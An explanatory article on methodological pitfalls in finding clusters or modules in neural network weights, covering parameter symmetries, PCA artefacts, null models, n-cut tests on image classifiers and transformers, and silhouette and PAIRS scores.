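Rescaling is harmless for ReLU units but not for sigmoid or tanh units, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) explains. Tanh units have a different symmetry, which Theiss, Saxe and colleagues list in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026). Reversing the signs of all of a tanh unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged but moves the unit's dot to the opposite side of the origin. Doing this to half the units in a tight cluster would split it into two. Treating each vector and its negative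 as the same point removes the problem.

Real training might not leave units as unbalanced as E and H, because weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, discourages such imbalance. The squares of unit E's three weights add up to 42 before rescaling and to more than 4,100 afterwards. With enough weight decay, training would shrink the incoming weights and enlarge the outgoing one until both vectors had a length of about 2.5.

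Punjwani and Heck's nodes use GELU, for which rescaling changes the output slightly, but their weight decay was far too weak to even out lengths that differed from the start. They used the AdamW optimiser, which normally shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. Their values of 0.00003 and 0.0001 make that fraction at most three billionths, so even a million steps would shrink a weight by only 0.3%.

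### The same function from different weights

Reordering the units in a layer, together with their outgoing weights, also leaves the network's function unchanged, whichever nonlinear function the units use. A layer of d units has d! possible orders, which is over 3.6 million for ten units. Reordering doesn't change the distances in a plot where each dot is one unit's incoming weights, but it can when each dot is a whole matrix. In the four-unit network, listing the incoming weights in the order A, B, C, D gives (3, 2, 2, 3, −1, 0, 0, −1). Swapping A and B gives (2, 3, 3, 2, −1, 0, 0, −1), which is 2 away from the first point although the network is the same. A researcher who compares separately trained networks should match up their units first.

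Theiss and colleagues also describe changes that add units. For example, we could replace unit G with ten copies that each have an outgoing weight of 0.1. The output stays the same, but the plot gains nine dots on top of G. The units in this cluster are similar, but we can't infer its importance from its size. A unit whose outgoing weights are all zero can have any incoming weights, so its dot could be anywhere.

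Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show in *Not all solutions are created equal* how much freedom this kind of redundancy can allow. They studied linear networks with one hidden layer, where the hidden units' activity can be mixed in any reversible way as long as the output weights undo the mixing. For a task that placed items in a hierarchy, they found weights that gave the right answers while the items' hidden activations, plotted as dots, formed the shape of an elephant.

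Choosing weights by hand shows what is possible but doesn't show what training does. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* describes three small transformers that learned to predict a random sequence with four states. They differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. All three came close to the best possible accuracy, but the cosine similarity between their weights was near zero. Some of that difference could come from the order of the units, but the networks also used differently oriented subspaces for the task.

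Some conditions narrow the possibilities. Braun and colleagues found that the training data fix the similarities between items' activations if the weights are as small as the task allows. They also found that networks need task-specific activations if their answers have to withstand random changes to the weights. But even the smallest-weight solutions allow rotations that mix the hidden units, which would rearrange a plot with one dot per unit.

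### Node embeddings across seeds and dimensions

Node embeddings also vary from one training run to the next. Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, tested seven models that learn embeddings for knowledge graphs, which store facts such as "France has the capital Paris" as links between items. They trained each model five times with different seeds and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours across runs.

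A model called DistMult had almost the same overall score in each run on a graph of 14,541 items (0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.002). But an item kept on average only 5.6 of its ten nearest neighbours from one run to another. Rotating or uniformly stretching an embedding does not change which items are nearest neighbours, so neither can explain the difference. By chance, an item would keep fewer than 0.01 of its ten neighbours on average, so much of the structure does reappear, but a cluster drawn from one run could gain or lose many members in the next.

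Méroué and colleagues then varied one source of randomness at a time: the starting values, the order of the training examples, the false examples used for comparison, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Each source alone caused about as much instability as all of them together. Using a different type of graphics chip with the same seeds caused a similar amount. They question the practice of clustering such embeddings.

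The number of coordinates, or dimensions, in each embedding also affects its stability, and the researcher chooses this number before training. Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026), in *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, trained more than 150,000 embeddings with five methods and between 4 and 4,096 dimensions. The effect on stability varied by method. Node2vec, which learns from random walks through a graph, generally became more stable with more dimensions. With GraphSAGE, which combines information from neighbouring nodes, nearest neighbours were most stable at intermediate numbers of dimensions. The number of dimensions that gave the most stable embeddings often did not give the most accurate ones, so choosing it by accuracy does not guarantee reproducible clusters.

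These studies embedded nodes of existing graphs, whereas Punjwani and Heck's eight nodes are parts of the model itself. GraphSAGE is the closest comparison because it also updates each node from its neighbours, but the instability in Punjwani and Heck's model may differ in size. A researcher could measure it directly by retraining the model with several seeds and vector lengths, matching the nodes across runs, and counting how often each pair falls in the same cluster.

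## Reducing the weights to two or three dimensions

A PCA plot shows where each dot lies along two or three directions and leaves out its position along all the others. The directions are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two dots in the full space is their squared distance in the plot plus their squared distance along the directions left out of the plot. Two dots are therefore at least as far apart in the full space as they are in the plot, and dots that look close together may actually be far apart.

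Plotting points in fewer dimensions can shrink the distances between them and create clusters that the original points don't have. The points (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1) are the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Every pair is 2.83 apart, so no points are grouped more closely than others. But if we plot only the first coordinate, two points land on 1 and two on −1, which looks like two perfect clusters.

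### Large variance without any function

PCA ranks directions by how much the weights vary along them, regardless of how much that variation affects the network's output. Suppose four ReLU units receive two inputs from an image. The first input is a corner pixel that is zero in every image, and the second can be positive or negative. The first input's weights therefore never affect the output, so fitting the data does not change them.

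| Unit | Weight on the corner pixel | Weight on the second input | Responds when the second input is |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 5 | 1 | Positive |
| K | 5 | −1 | Negative |
| L | −5 | 1 | Positive |
| M | −5 | −1 | Negative |

J and L do exactly the same thing, as do K and M. But the first component is the corner pixel's axis, which accounts for 96% of the variance, so a plot of it groups J with K and L with M. The only difference that matters is in the remaining 4%, which the plot discards.

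One remedy is to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its input before running PCA. The corner pixel's weights then become zero, and the plot pairs the units correctly. Researchers can also test the components by running the network, as Kitouni and colleagues did with embeddings and activations. For a weight plot, they would rebuild every weight vector from the plotted components alone, put the rebuilt vectors back into the network and measure its accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the plot has left out something the network relies on.

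Giving an axis a meaning, such as "the logic direction", is also risky. In *Estimating the construct validity of Principal Components Analysis*, Hope, Price and colleagues (2024) generated artificial data from hidden causes they had chosen, then checked how often a component matched one cause and no other. Averaged over their other settings, the components matched 58% of the time with two causes, 35% with five and 20% with ten. Neither a high share of the variance nor reappearance in new data reliably showed that a component matched a single cause. Clusters can still be real when the axes have no meaning, but such axes can't explain them.

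### Few dots in many dimensions

A high share of the variance in the first three principal components means less when there are few points. Once we subtract the mean from n points, they add up to zero, so the last point is fixed by the others and at most n − 1 components have any variance. PCA puts the components with the most variance first, so the first three together must hold at least 3/(n − 1) of the total.

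For eight nodes, as in Punjwani and Heck's model, this minimum is 3/7, or 43%, even if the vectors are random. With four dots the minimum is 100%, with 31 it is 10%, and with 301 it is 1%. Random vectors usually exceed the minimum because some components have slightly more variance than others by chance, and PCA selects those. The excess is small when the vectors have thousands of coordinates and larger when they have only a few dozen.

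Rescaling the components can erase clusters. Some researchers "whiten" their data, which means rescaling the components until all have the same variance. Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, prove that if n points have at least n − 1 coordinates, whitening all their components puts every pair at the same distance, √(2(n − 1)). For eight nodes this distance is 3.74, whatever the network has learned, so any clusters in the original vectors are lost. The proof assumes that the data contain no redundancies, such as two identical points.

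### Rotating the plot until groups appear

Punjwani and Heck write that rotating their three-dimensional plot "reveals distinct groupings". Rotation helps because any single view on a flat screen hides one of the three dimensions. But each new angle is another chance to find a pattern, and a reader who sees only the best view can't tell how many others the researcher tried.

For a small number of dots, we can calculate how much rotation helps. Suppose we colour n dots red or blue by tossing a coin for each. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can separate the colours completely for

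2[C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d)]

of the 2ⁿ possible colourings, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This formula, which Thomas Cover published in 1965, assumes that the dots have no special alignment. With eight dots in three dimensions it gives 2(1 + 7 + 21 + 35) = 128 of 256 colourings. If a flat boundary separates the colours in three dimensions, we can turn the plot until we see the boundary edge-on, and the colours then fall on opposite sides of a line.

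| Number of dots | One axis | One flat plot | Best rotation of a 3D plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6% | 23% | 50% |
| 12 | 0.6% | 3% | 11% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 0.04% | 0.2% |

Half of all random colourings of eight dots therefore look perfectly separated from some angle. With 20 dots this almost never happens, so rotation alone is unlikely to explain a clean separation of many dots. A researcher has far more chances to find an apparent separation if they also choose which vectors to include, pick three components out of many, or accept some overlap between the colours.

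Searching all the dimensions removes the limit. For eight dots in seven dimensions, the formula gives all 256 colourings. Pires and Branco prove the stronger result that if n points each have at least n − 1 coordinates, then whatever two-dimensional arrangement we choose, some flat view of the points matches it, apart from stretching or slanting. They demonstrate this with 400 photographs of faces, each with 10,304 pixels, by finding a view in which the photographs form a shape chosen in advance. They also find a view of 62 tissue samples, with measurements of 2,000 genes, that separates the 22 normal samples from the 40 tumours. The separation was still noticeable when they used only ten randomly chosen genes, though some of it may be real, since tumours do differ from normal tissue.

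These views are rare. In 1984, Diaconis and Freedman showed that most randomly chosen directions through a large, high-dimensional cloud give something close to a bell curve. *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) explains that the rare views don't conflict with this result, which concerns typical directions in very large datasets rather than what a search can find in a finite one. What a search can find is also limited when the dots greatly outnumber the dimensions or their number grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. According to *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026), purely random data have views that depart from a bell curve, but only by a bounded amount, and some of these may be too hard for any practical method to find.

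The simplest protection is to choose the components and the angle before looking at the colours. If the researcher searches for them instead, the fair comparison is with the result of an equally long search through random data.

### Paths through training

Some of the best-known PCA artefacts come from a different kind of plot, in which each dot represents the whole network at one moment during training. The dots form a path when joined in order.

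Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a random walk, a path in which every step is an independent random vector. They proved that, for a long walk in a very large number of dimensions, component k holds a share of the variance equal to

6/(π²k²).

The first three components hold 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance, or 83% altogether, even though the walk has no preferred direction. This happens because positions close in time are also close in space, so the direction with the most variance separates early positions from late ones.

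The path also looks smooth. Its position on component k after t of n steps follows the wave cos(πkt/n). If we call the first coordinate x, the second is proportional to 2x² − 1, so the plot shows a parabola. Plotting one such wave against another gives a Lissajous curve. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions and found that the path matched these curves very closely.

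A path like this can seem to contain clusters. Its first component follows a cosine wave, which changes slowly near its highest and lowest points. The first quarter of the steps therefore falls within 15% of the range at one end of this component, and the last quarter within 15% at the other. A reader could mistake these crowded ends for an early and a late stage of learning.

Real training can look similar. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the weights of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, as it trained. Its path resembled a random walk with a steady drift in one direction. The network reached 71% accuracy, so it was learning, but the smooth curve and high share of variance would have appeared even without learning.

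A related artefact appears in recordings of brain activity. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss a finding by Shinn, published the same year, that PCA can produce "phantom oscillations": wave-shaped components from data that contain no waves. Signals that change smoothly, or that have the same shape but start at slightly different times, are enough to cause them. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simple example. Every neuron follows the same single bump of activity, z(t), but neuron i has its own strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. Its activity is then approximately

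aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t),

where z′ is the rate at which the bump rises or falls. Without the shifts, one component would describe all the neurons. With them, PCA finds a second component that goes up and then down, although no neuron does anything except produce one bump.

Phantom oscillations can also appear in data ordered by something other than time. Embeddings of consecutive numbers can form a smooth sequence, so Kitouni and colleagues checked whether their spirals had this problem. In phantom oscillations, each component typically has its own frequency, and slower waves account for more of the variance. The separation of even from odd numbers in their plots doesn't fit that pattern, because the points switch sides from each number to the next.

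Neither artefact explains clusters of separate units, because the units in a layer have no natural order and neighbouring rows of a weight matrix need not be similar. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also considered random walks with a pull back towards the centre. If the pull is strong enough to make each position independent of the last, all the principal components have about the same variance, apart from chance differences, which PCA sorts by size. Independent random weight vectors behave the same way, so the 61% figure is the wrong comparison for them. The results on few dots and on choosing a view, however, apply to clusters too.

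### How one study checked a turning point

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues show how to use a path plot despite these problems. They trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from up to 16 examples in the input and predict the next value. Each transformer saw a different number of rules in training. Those that saw an intermediate number first approached ridge regression, a general method that works for any rule, and later specialised in the rules they had seen.

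Each dot in the researchers' plot represents one transformer's predictions on 512 fixed sequences at one moment in training. Over training, the dots trace paths that bend towards ridge regression and then turn away. A random walk can also produce a turn, so the researchers ran several checks.

- They measured each transformer's error on new rules, which doesn't involve PCA. The error was lowest at about the time of the turn. They write that they trust the turn only because of this agreement.
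- They calculated the predictions of ridge regression and of the specialised method, and marked both in the plot without using them to choose the components.
- They plotted four components, because the first two held only 27.5% of the variance.
- They changed which moments of training they included. Using moments spaced more closely early in training gave similar curves to the original plot, but evenly spaced moments gave fairly different ones.

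The error measurement is the strongest of these checks because its result could have contradicted the plot. Removing the units in a cluster and measuring how much the network's performance drops would be a comparable check on a plot of clusters.

### Node vectors that drift apart

Punjwani and Heck also rely on change over training. They interpret the falling similarity in their node heatmaps as growing specialisation, but random changes to the nodes would also make similarity fall.

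Suppose each node's vector is a shared part m plus its own noise, so that v₁ = m + e₁ and v₂ = m + e₂. Each noise vector has squared length s. In a space with many dimensions, independent random vectors are almost perpendicular to one another and to m, so their products with each other and with m are close to zero. This leaves

v₁ · v₂ ≈ |m|², and |v₁|² ≈ |v₂|² ≈ |m|² + s.

Cosine similarity is the first quantity divided by the product of the two lengths, so it is approximately

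|m|²/(|m|² + s).

If the noise comes from independent random steps, s grows in proportion to the number of steps. As an illustration, let |m|² be 1 and let s grow by 0.05 per epoch. At the five epochs shown in the heatmaps, the similarity would be:

| Epoch | 1 | 6 | 11 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The nodes start out alike and become much less similar without learning anything. Uneven noise can also make particular nodes stand out. If the noise in nodes 1 and 2 has squared lengths s₁ and s₂, their similarity is |m|²/√((|m|² + s₁)(|m|² + s₂)). A node with unusually large noise is therefore less similar to every other node. Its row and column in the heatmap are pale, so a reader could mistake it for a specialist.

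This calculation shows that we should expect similarity to fall with or without specialisation, though it can't tell us what happened in Punjwani and Heck's model, because training isn't pure noise.

Subtracting the average node vector at each epoch removes m, the component common to all nodes, which helps to distinguish shared learned features from independent noise. Independent noise of equal size then gives an average similarity of −1/(n − 1) at every epoch, or −0.14 for eight nodes. If some nodes come to share learned features, their similarity to each other should rise well above that value, while their similarity to the other nodes falls below it. The researcher would still need to test what such groups do. The researcher could also retrain the model with the answers shuffled among the problems. If similarity falls just as much, the fall doesn't depend on learning to solve the problems.

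### A separation that vanished with more prompts

Separation along the leading components can also come from the choice of examples. Korun (2026), in *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, studied the same version of GPT-2 that Punjwani and Heck built into their model, using three types of prompt meant to cause different kinds of error. The prompts were vague openings such as "For example", text containing ambiguous words, or nonsense for the model to continue. Korun grouped activations into 40 clusters and measured how evenly each new activation's similarity was spread across them.

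With 15 prompts of each type, the three types differed significantly on this measure in 90% of 20 runs, but with 30 of each they differed in only 5% of runs, about what chance would produce at the usual significance threshold. The runs had used different random seeds to generate text but the same prompts, so repeating them could not show that the result depended on those prompts.

Korun traced the false result to the first 16 components, which held 98% of the variance. In those components, the difference between nonsense and ambiguous prompts was significant after correction in all 20 runs. Components 513 to 768 held less than 0.1% of the variance, yet the same two types differed there on another measure in 16 of 20 runs. Korun considers this second difference genuine, but the analysis of separate groups of components used only the original 15 prompts of each type, so more prompts might remove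 it too.

The study concerns activations rather than weights, but the same problem could affect a plot of node embeddings, or a weight plot coloured by the units' responses to a few examples. In either case, repeating the analysis with new examples of each type, as well as new seeds, would test for the problem.

### t-SNE and UMAP

Like UMAP, t-SNE prioritises keeping neighbours together. Unlike PCA, both methods can stretch distances as well as shrink them, so the width of a gap or the size of a cluster has no fixed meaning, and a continuous cloud can appear as separate clusters. The plot can also change with the random seed and with settings such as the number of neighbours. These methods can reveal groups that are missing from a PCA plot because they separate only along later components, but a researcher should confirm any groups using the original distances.

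More flexible methods have the same general problem. Dyer and Kording mention jPCA, a variant of PCA that is used to find rotating patterns in brain activity and has shown them where none exist.

### What to report with the plot

A reader can judge a projection much better if the researcher reports four things.

- **Variance explained.** Give the share for each plotted component, the number of dots and the number of coordinates. For a small set of dots, compare the total with 3/(n − 1) and with the share that random vectors of the same size produce.
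- **Further components.** Plot at least the next few, using the same colours. If the groups overlap there, that doesn't refute them, since a real difference can lie along one direction. If a different grouping appears, the first plot shows only one of several ways to divide the units.
- **Distances in the full space.** Compare the average distance within each group with the average distance between groups, using every coordinate. In the tetrahedron, members of the same apparent cluster are 2.83 apart, exactly as far as members of different clusters.
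- **The same plot for random data.** Shuffle each coordinate separately among the units, which keeps its mean and variance but breaks up any combinations that define a group. Then repeat every step, including the selection of vectors and the search for a good angle.

Pires and Branco recommend this last comparison for any study with many measurements and few objects, and their example shows why. When they applied five methods for finding outliers to the 62 tissue samples, one method, ROBPCA, flagged 10 of the 40 tumours. They then generated 500 artificial datasets from normal distributions, keeping the group sizes, means and covariances the same. In the artificial data, ROBPCA flagged a median of 12 out of 40, although its settings should have led it to flag about one.

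## Testing whether the clusters exceed chance

Clustering algorithms return clusters from any data. For example, 100 dots evenly spaced along a line contain no groups, but k-means with two centres will still split them into two clusters of 50. A researcher therefore has to test whether the clusters are tighter than those the same algorithm finds in a null model. The test has four steps.

1. Choose a score for how well the clusters separate.
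2. Cluster the real network and record its score.
3. Build many null copies, cluster each one in the same way and record their scores. If the researcher tried several numbers of clusters on the real network, each copy needs the same search.
4. Count the copies that score at least as well as the real network. If b of m copies do, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1).

Adding one counts the real network among the possible arrangements, so p cannot be zero. With 50 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, however strong the clusters are.

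### What each null model rules out

Each null model keeps some properties of the trained network and destroys others. If the trained network is more strongly clustered than the null model, the properties they share can't explain the difference.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | The design and the method of drawing starting weights | Clusters that exist before training |
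| Same design trained on random labels | The design and the training method | Clusters that any training produces |
| Weights shuffled within each layer | Each layer's set of weights | Clusters that come from having a few large weights or many zeros |
| Only non-zero weights shuffled | Also which units connect | Clusters that come from the pattern of pruning |
| One Gaussian with the same covariance | The mean, spread and correlations of the coordinates | A stretched cloud that looks like several groups |

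The first two null models suit both connection graphs and weight plots. The two shuffles suit graphs best, and the Gaussian suits clouds of points. A network's clusters can exceed chance under one null model but not another, so a claim that clusters "exceed chance" means little unless the researcher names the null model.

### The normalised cut

In 2021, Filan and colleagues ran the most detailed early tests of this kind. They turned each network into a graph whose nodes were its units, including the input pixels and the outputs. Each link's strength was the absolute value of the weight between two units. In convolutional networks, each node was a channel (the output of one filter), and a link's strength was the sum of the absolute weights between two channels.

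Their score, the normalised cut or n-cut, adds up one fraction for each group:

n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, outside)/vol(Xᵢ).

Here W(Xᵢ, outside) is the total strength of the links that leave group Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of the link strengths at every node in the group, so links between two nodes in the group count twice.

Suppose a layer connects two inputs to two outputs. Each input has a weight of 0.9 to its own output and 0.1 to the other. If we group each input with its own output, two links of 0.1 leave each group, and each group has a volume of 2. Dividing the weight that leaves each group by the group's volume gives 0.2/2 = 0.1, and adding the results for the two groups gives an n-cut of 0.2.

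Trying every possible grouping would take too long in a large network, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which finds a good grouping in three steps.

1. Write the link strengths as a table A. Divide each row by its total and subtract the result from the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This gives the normalised Laplacian.
2. Find the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, one for each group wanted. Each node's entries in these eigenvectors become its coordinates.
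3. Run k-means on those coordinates.

In the small example, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector has the same entry for every node. The next eigenvalue is 0.2. Its eigenvector has the entry 1 for the first input and its output, and −1 for the second input and its output, so k-means recovers the two groups.

The shuffle test compares this layer with rearrangements of its own weights. Two weights of 0.9 and two of 0.1 can fill the four places in six ways. Two of these arrangements have the large weights on a diagonal and an n-cut of 0.2. The other four put both large weights on the same input or the same output, and their best n-cut is 1.05. Two of the six arrangements therefore match the original's n-cut, so p = 2/6 = 1/3. The layer is clearly divided, but it has too few weights for a shuffle test to distinguish that division from chance.

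### Small networks, dropout and pruning

Filan and colleagues tested networks with far more weights. Their basic design had four hidden layers of 256 units, which gives 65,536 weights between each pair of neighbouring hidden layers. They divided each network into 12 groups and compared it with 50 shuffled copies. They trained five networks in each condition to recognise handwritten digits, then pruned 90% of the weights and trained further.

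Some conditions used dropout. Others added a penalty to the training error, based on the sum of the weights' absolute values (L1) or squares (L2).

| Training | Stage | Average n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Before pruning | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | Before pruning | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | Before pruning | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
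| L2 | Before pruning | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| Ordinary | After pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | After pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | After pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | After pruning | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a group's link strength that leads outside the group. This share is 84% for ordinary networks before pruning and 70% for pruned networks trained with dropout. Even the pruned dropout networks are far from being sets of separate parts. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes its trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

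Whether the L1 networks cluster more than chance depends on the null model. Before pruning, their n-cut of 9.06 was below the 10.2 to 10.4 of untrained networks, which indicates more clustering, but well above the 6.50 obtained by shuffling their own weights. The shuffled value is probably so low because an L1 penalty leaves a few large weights among many tiny ones. Shuffling these can leave small sets of units almost disconnected from the rest, and such sets add little to the n-cut.

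The same problem can affect trained networks. Filan and colleagues sometimes found n-cuts close to zero with the L2 penalty, apparently because small groups had become effectively disconnected while most of the network remained undivided. They retrained those networks until the n-cut was well above zero. This makes the comparison uneven unless researchers screen the shuffled copies in the same way. Reporting the size of every group along with the n-cut would let readers spot such cases.

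Pruning could also create groups through the pattern of links it leaves. To test this, Filan and colleagues shuffled only the non-zero weights in some of the pruned networks. Networks shuffled this way had lower n-cuts than those with all their weights shuffled, so the pattern of remaining links did contribute. The trained networks had even lower n-cuts, so the placement of strong and weak weights contributed too.

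The result also depended on the number of groups. In another test, the researchers compared each of 40 pruned networks with 320 shuffled copies of itself. No network clustered better than all its shuffled copies when divided into two groups, but 37 did with four groups and all 40 did with seven. A researcher who tries several numbers of groups should therefore report the results for all of them, or repeat the search on every shuffled copy.

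The results also depended on the images and the network design. The 2020 version included ten networks trained without dropout on small grey photographs. Only one was more clustered than all 320 of its shuffled copies, and five were less clustered than all of theirs. In the 2021 study, none of the 40 pruned small convolutional networks was more clustered than all its shuffled copies. Larger convolutional networks trained on small colour photographs usually passed this test only with both dropout and pruning.

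### Large image classifiers

Filan and colleagues also tested six published networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 100 shuffles for each.

| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 5.0% | 0.01 |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 4.2% | 0.01 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 7.2% | 0.01 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 0.9% | 0.01 |
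| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 1.4% | 0.01 |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 1.1% | 0.02 |

All six networks were more clustered than almost any shuffle of their weights, but some of the differences are tiny. ResNet-50's n-cut is dozens of standard deviations below the average for its shuffles, yet only 1.4% lower. Large networks have so many weights that their shuffles all score nearly the same, so even a slight difference is statistically significant. A report should therefore give the size of the difference as well as the p-value. The test also used only one copy of each network, so the results don't show how much the difference would vary between training runs of the same design.

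### Two images side by side

Filan and colleagues built "halves" datasets to test whether networks cluster because their parts compute different things. Each picture contained two narrow images side by side. In the "same" version, both images belonged to one class, which the network had to name. In the "different" version, the two classes were chosen at random, and the network had to add their numbers and give the last digit of the sum. A network could solve the second task by processing each half separately and combining the results at the end, so the researchers expected networks trained on that task to be more clustered.

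With handwritten digits, the gap in n-cut between networks and their shuffles was larger for the "different" version. After pruning, networks trained on the "different" version had an average n-cut of 8.46, compared with 9.18 for their shuffles. For the "same" version, the figures were 8.92 and 9.04. With pictures of clothing, the gap was only slightly larger for the "different" version (0.41 compared with 0.35), and the networks' n-cut was higher, at 8.64 compared with 8.45. These results fit the idea that separate computations encourage clustering, but the effect is not dependable enough to infer separate computations from a low n-cut.

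### Later tests on transformers

Hod and colleagues later extended these tests with measures of what the groups do, including the damage from removing them. Other researchers later adapted the comparison with chance to transformers, whose attention heads are linked only indirectly, through a shared vector.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how well the directions that one component writes to the shared vector match the directions that a later component reads. If W is the writer's matrix and R is the reader's, the coupling is

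C = ‖RW‖/(‖R‖‖W‖),

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If we rotate one side at random, the average of C² is exactly 1/d, where d is the length of the shared vector. For the smallest GPT-2 this is 1/768. A researcher can therefore compare each pair with chance without shuffling anything.

In untrained models, only 2–3% of attention head pairs were more than two standard deviations above chance, and a similar share were that far below it. In seven trained models, between 70% and 89% of pairs were that far above or below chance. Because so many pairs were above chance, Wang kept only those that stood out from other trained pairs of the same kind and the same distance between layers. In the smallest GPT-2, 1,051 of 28,512 candidate links remained, and the Louvain algorithm divided the heads into five communities.

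Louvain would divide even a random graph into communities, so links that exceed chance do not guarantee communities that exceed chance. Louvain looks for the grouping with the highest modularity score, Q. In Q, the link strength expected by chance between nodes i and j is kᵢkⱼ/2m, where kᵢ and kⱼ are the nodes' total link strengths and m is the total strength of all links in the graph. In the example with two inputs and two outputs, this is 1 × 1/4 = 0.25 for every pair, including the two inputs, which a layered network cannot connect. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports the related problem that Louvain produced groups spanning too few layers in layered networks.

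A better comparison is to rewire the graph at random, keeping each node's number of links, and run Louvain again. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, include this among four null models for graphs of attention heads. They also ran a positive control, which checks whether a method can find groups known to exist. In Llama-3.1-8B, each set of four heads shares some weights by design. The researchers clustered the heads by how their activity rose and fell together, and on average 79.5% of the heads in each set landed in the same community. The figure was still 68.5% when they shuffled the heads within each layer, so a reader who saw only the 79.5% would greatly overestimate how much the method had found.

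Another common test compares the clusters with random groups of the same sizes, but groups chosen to maximise a score will beat random groups on that score even in random data. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) avoids this problem by forming and testing its groups with different measurements. It groups units by correlated activity, then measures how well the groups summarise the effect of small changes in a layer's input on its output, and compares the result with 100 random partitions.

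### Scoring clusters of dots

For the dots in a weight plot, a common score is the silhouette. If a is a dot's average distance to the other members of its cluster and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is

s = (b − a)/max(a, b).

The silhouette score for the whole plot is the average of its dots' scores. In the four-unit network from the first section, unit A is 1.41 from B and on average 4.36 from C and D, so its score is (4.36 − 1.41)/4.36 = 0.68. The other three units have the same score, so the plot's score is also 0.68.

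The observed score looks high, but four dots are too few to show that it exceeds chance. If we keep the four first coordinates and the four second coordinates but pair them at random, two of the 24 possible pairings reach the observed score, so p = 1/12. Six more come within 0.02 of it.

No fixed silhouette value separates real clusters from false ones. Cutting a line of many evenly spread dots in half gives an average silhouette of about 0.63. In many dimensions, random dots are all about equally far apart, so their silhouettes are close to zero. The 0.309 that Lillian and colleagues found for their robot network, in 48 dimensions, could therefore be stronger evidence of real clusters than 0.63 on a line. A researcher could test this by clustering random data with the same number of dots and the same covariance, choosing the number of clusters in the same way.

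### PAIRS and ePAIRS

Neuroscientists have a test, the Projection Angle Index of Response Similarity (PAIRS), that does not require finding clusters first. It treats each neuron as an arrow from the origin. If the neurons fall into types, each arrow should have neighbours that point in almost the same direction.

*Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* applied the test to 2,380 neurons. The researchers used PCA to reduce each neuron's responses to eight numbers, found its nearest neighbours and averaged its angles with them. They took the median over all neurons and compared it with the median from 10,000 sets of random Gaussian vectors. The PAIRS index is

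(random angle − observed angle)/random angle.

An index of 0 means that neighbours are no closer in direction than expected by chance, and an index near 1 means that they point in almost the same direction. The researchers found values from 0.67 to 0.70 using between 2 and 39 neighbours.

A cloud without clusters can also give small angles if it is stretched. In a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud ten times as wide in one direction as in the other, about 67% of the arrows lie within 10 degrees of the long axis, compared with 11% in a round cloud. If the null model is round, the stretched cloud will seem to contain clusters.

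A variant called ePAIRS (elliptical PAIRS) corrects for this. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* describes fitting a single Gaussian with the same covariance as the data, drawing random neurons from it, and comparing the nearest-neighbour angles of the real and random neurons. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* uses a simpler version that matches the variance along each of seven dimensions.

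The same test works for weight vectors, with some precautions. Rescaling a ReLU unit changes the covariance of the set of weight vectors but not the direction of the unit's own vector, so the researcher should first scale all the vectors to the same length. If the analysis includes PCA, the researcher should generate random vectors with the full number of coordinates and apply PCA to them too. *Laminar differences in decision-related neural activity in dorsal premotor cortex* instead draws its random data directly in the two dimensions of the plot, which leaves out any effect of the projection.

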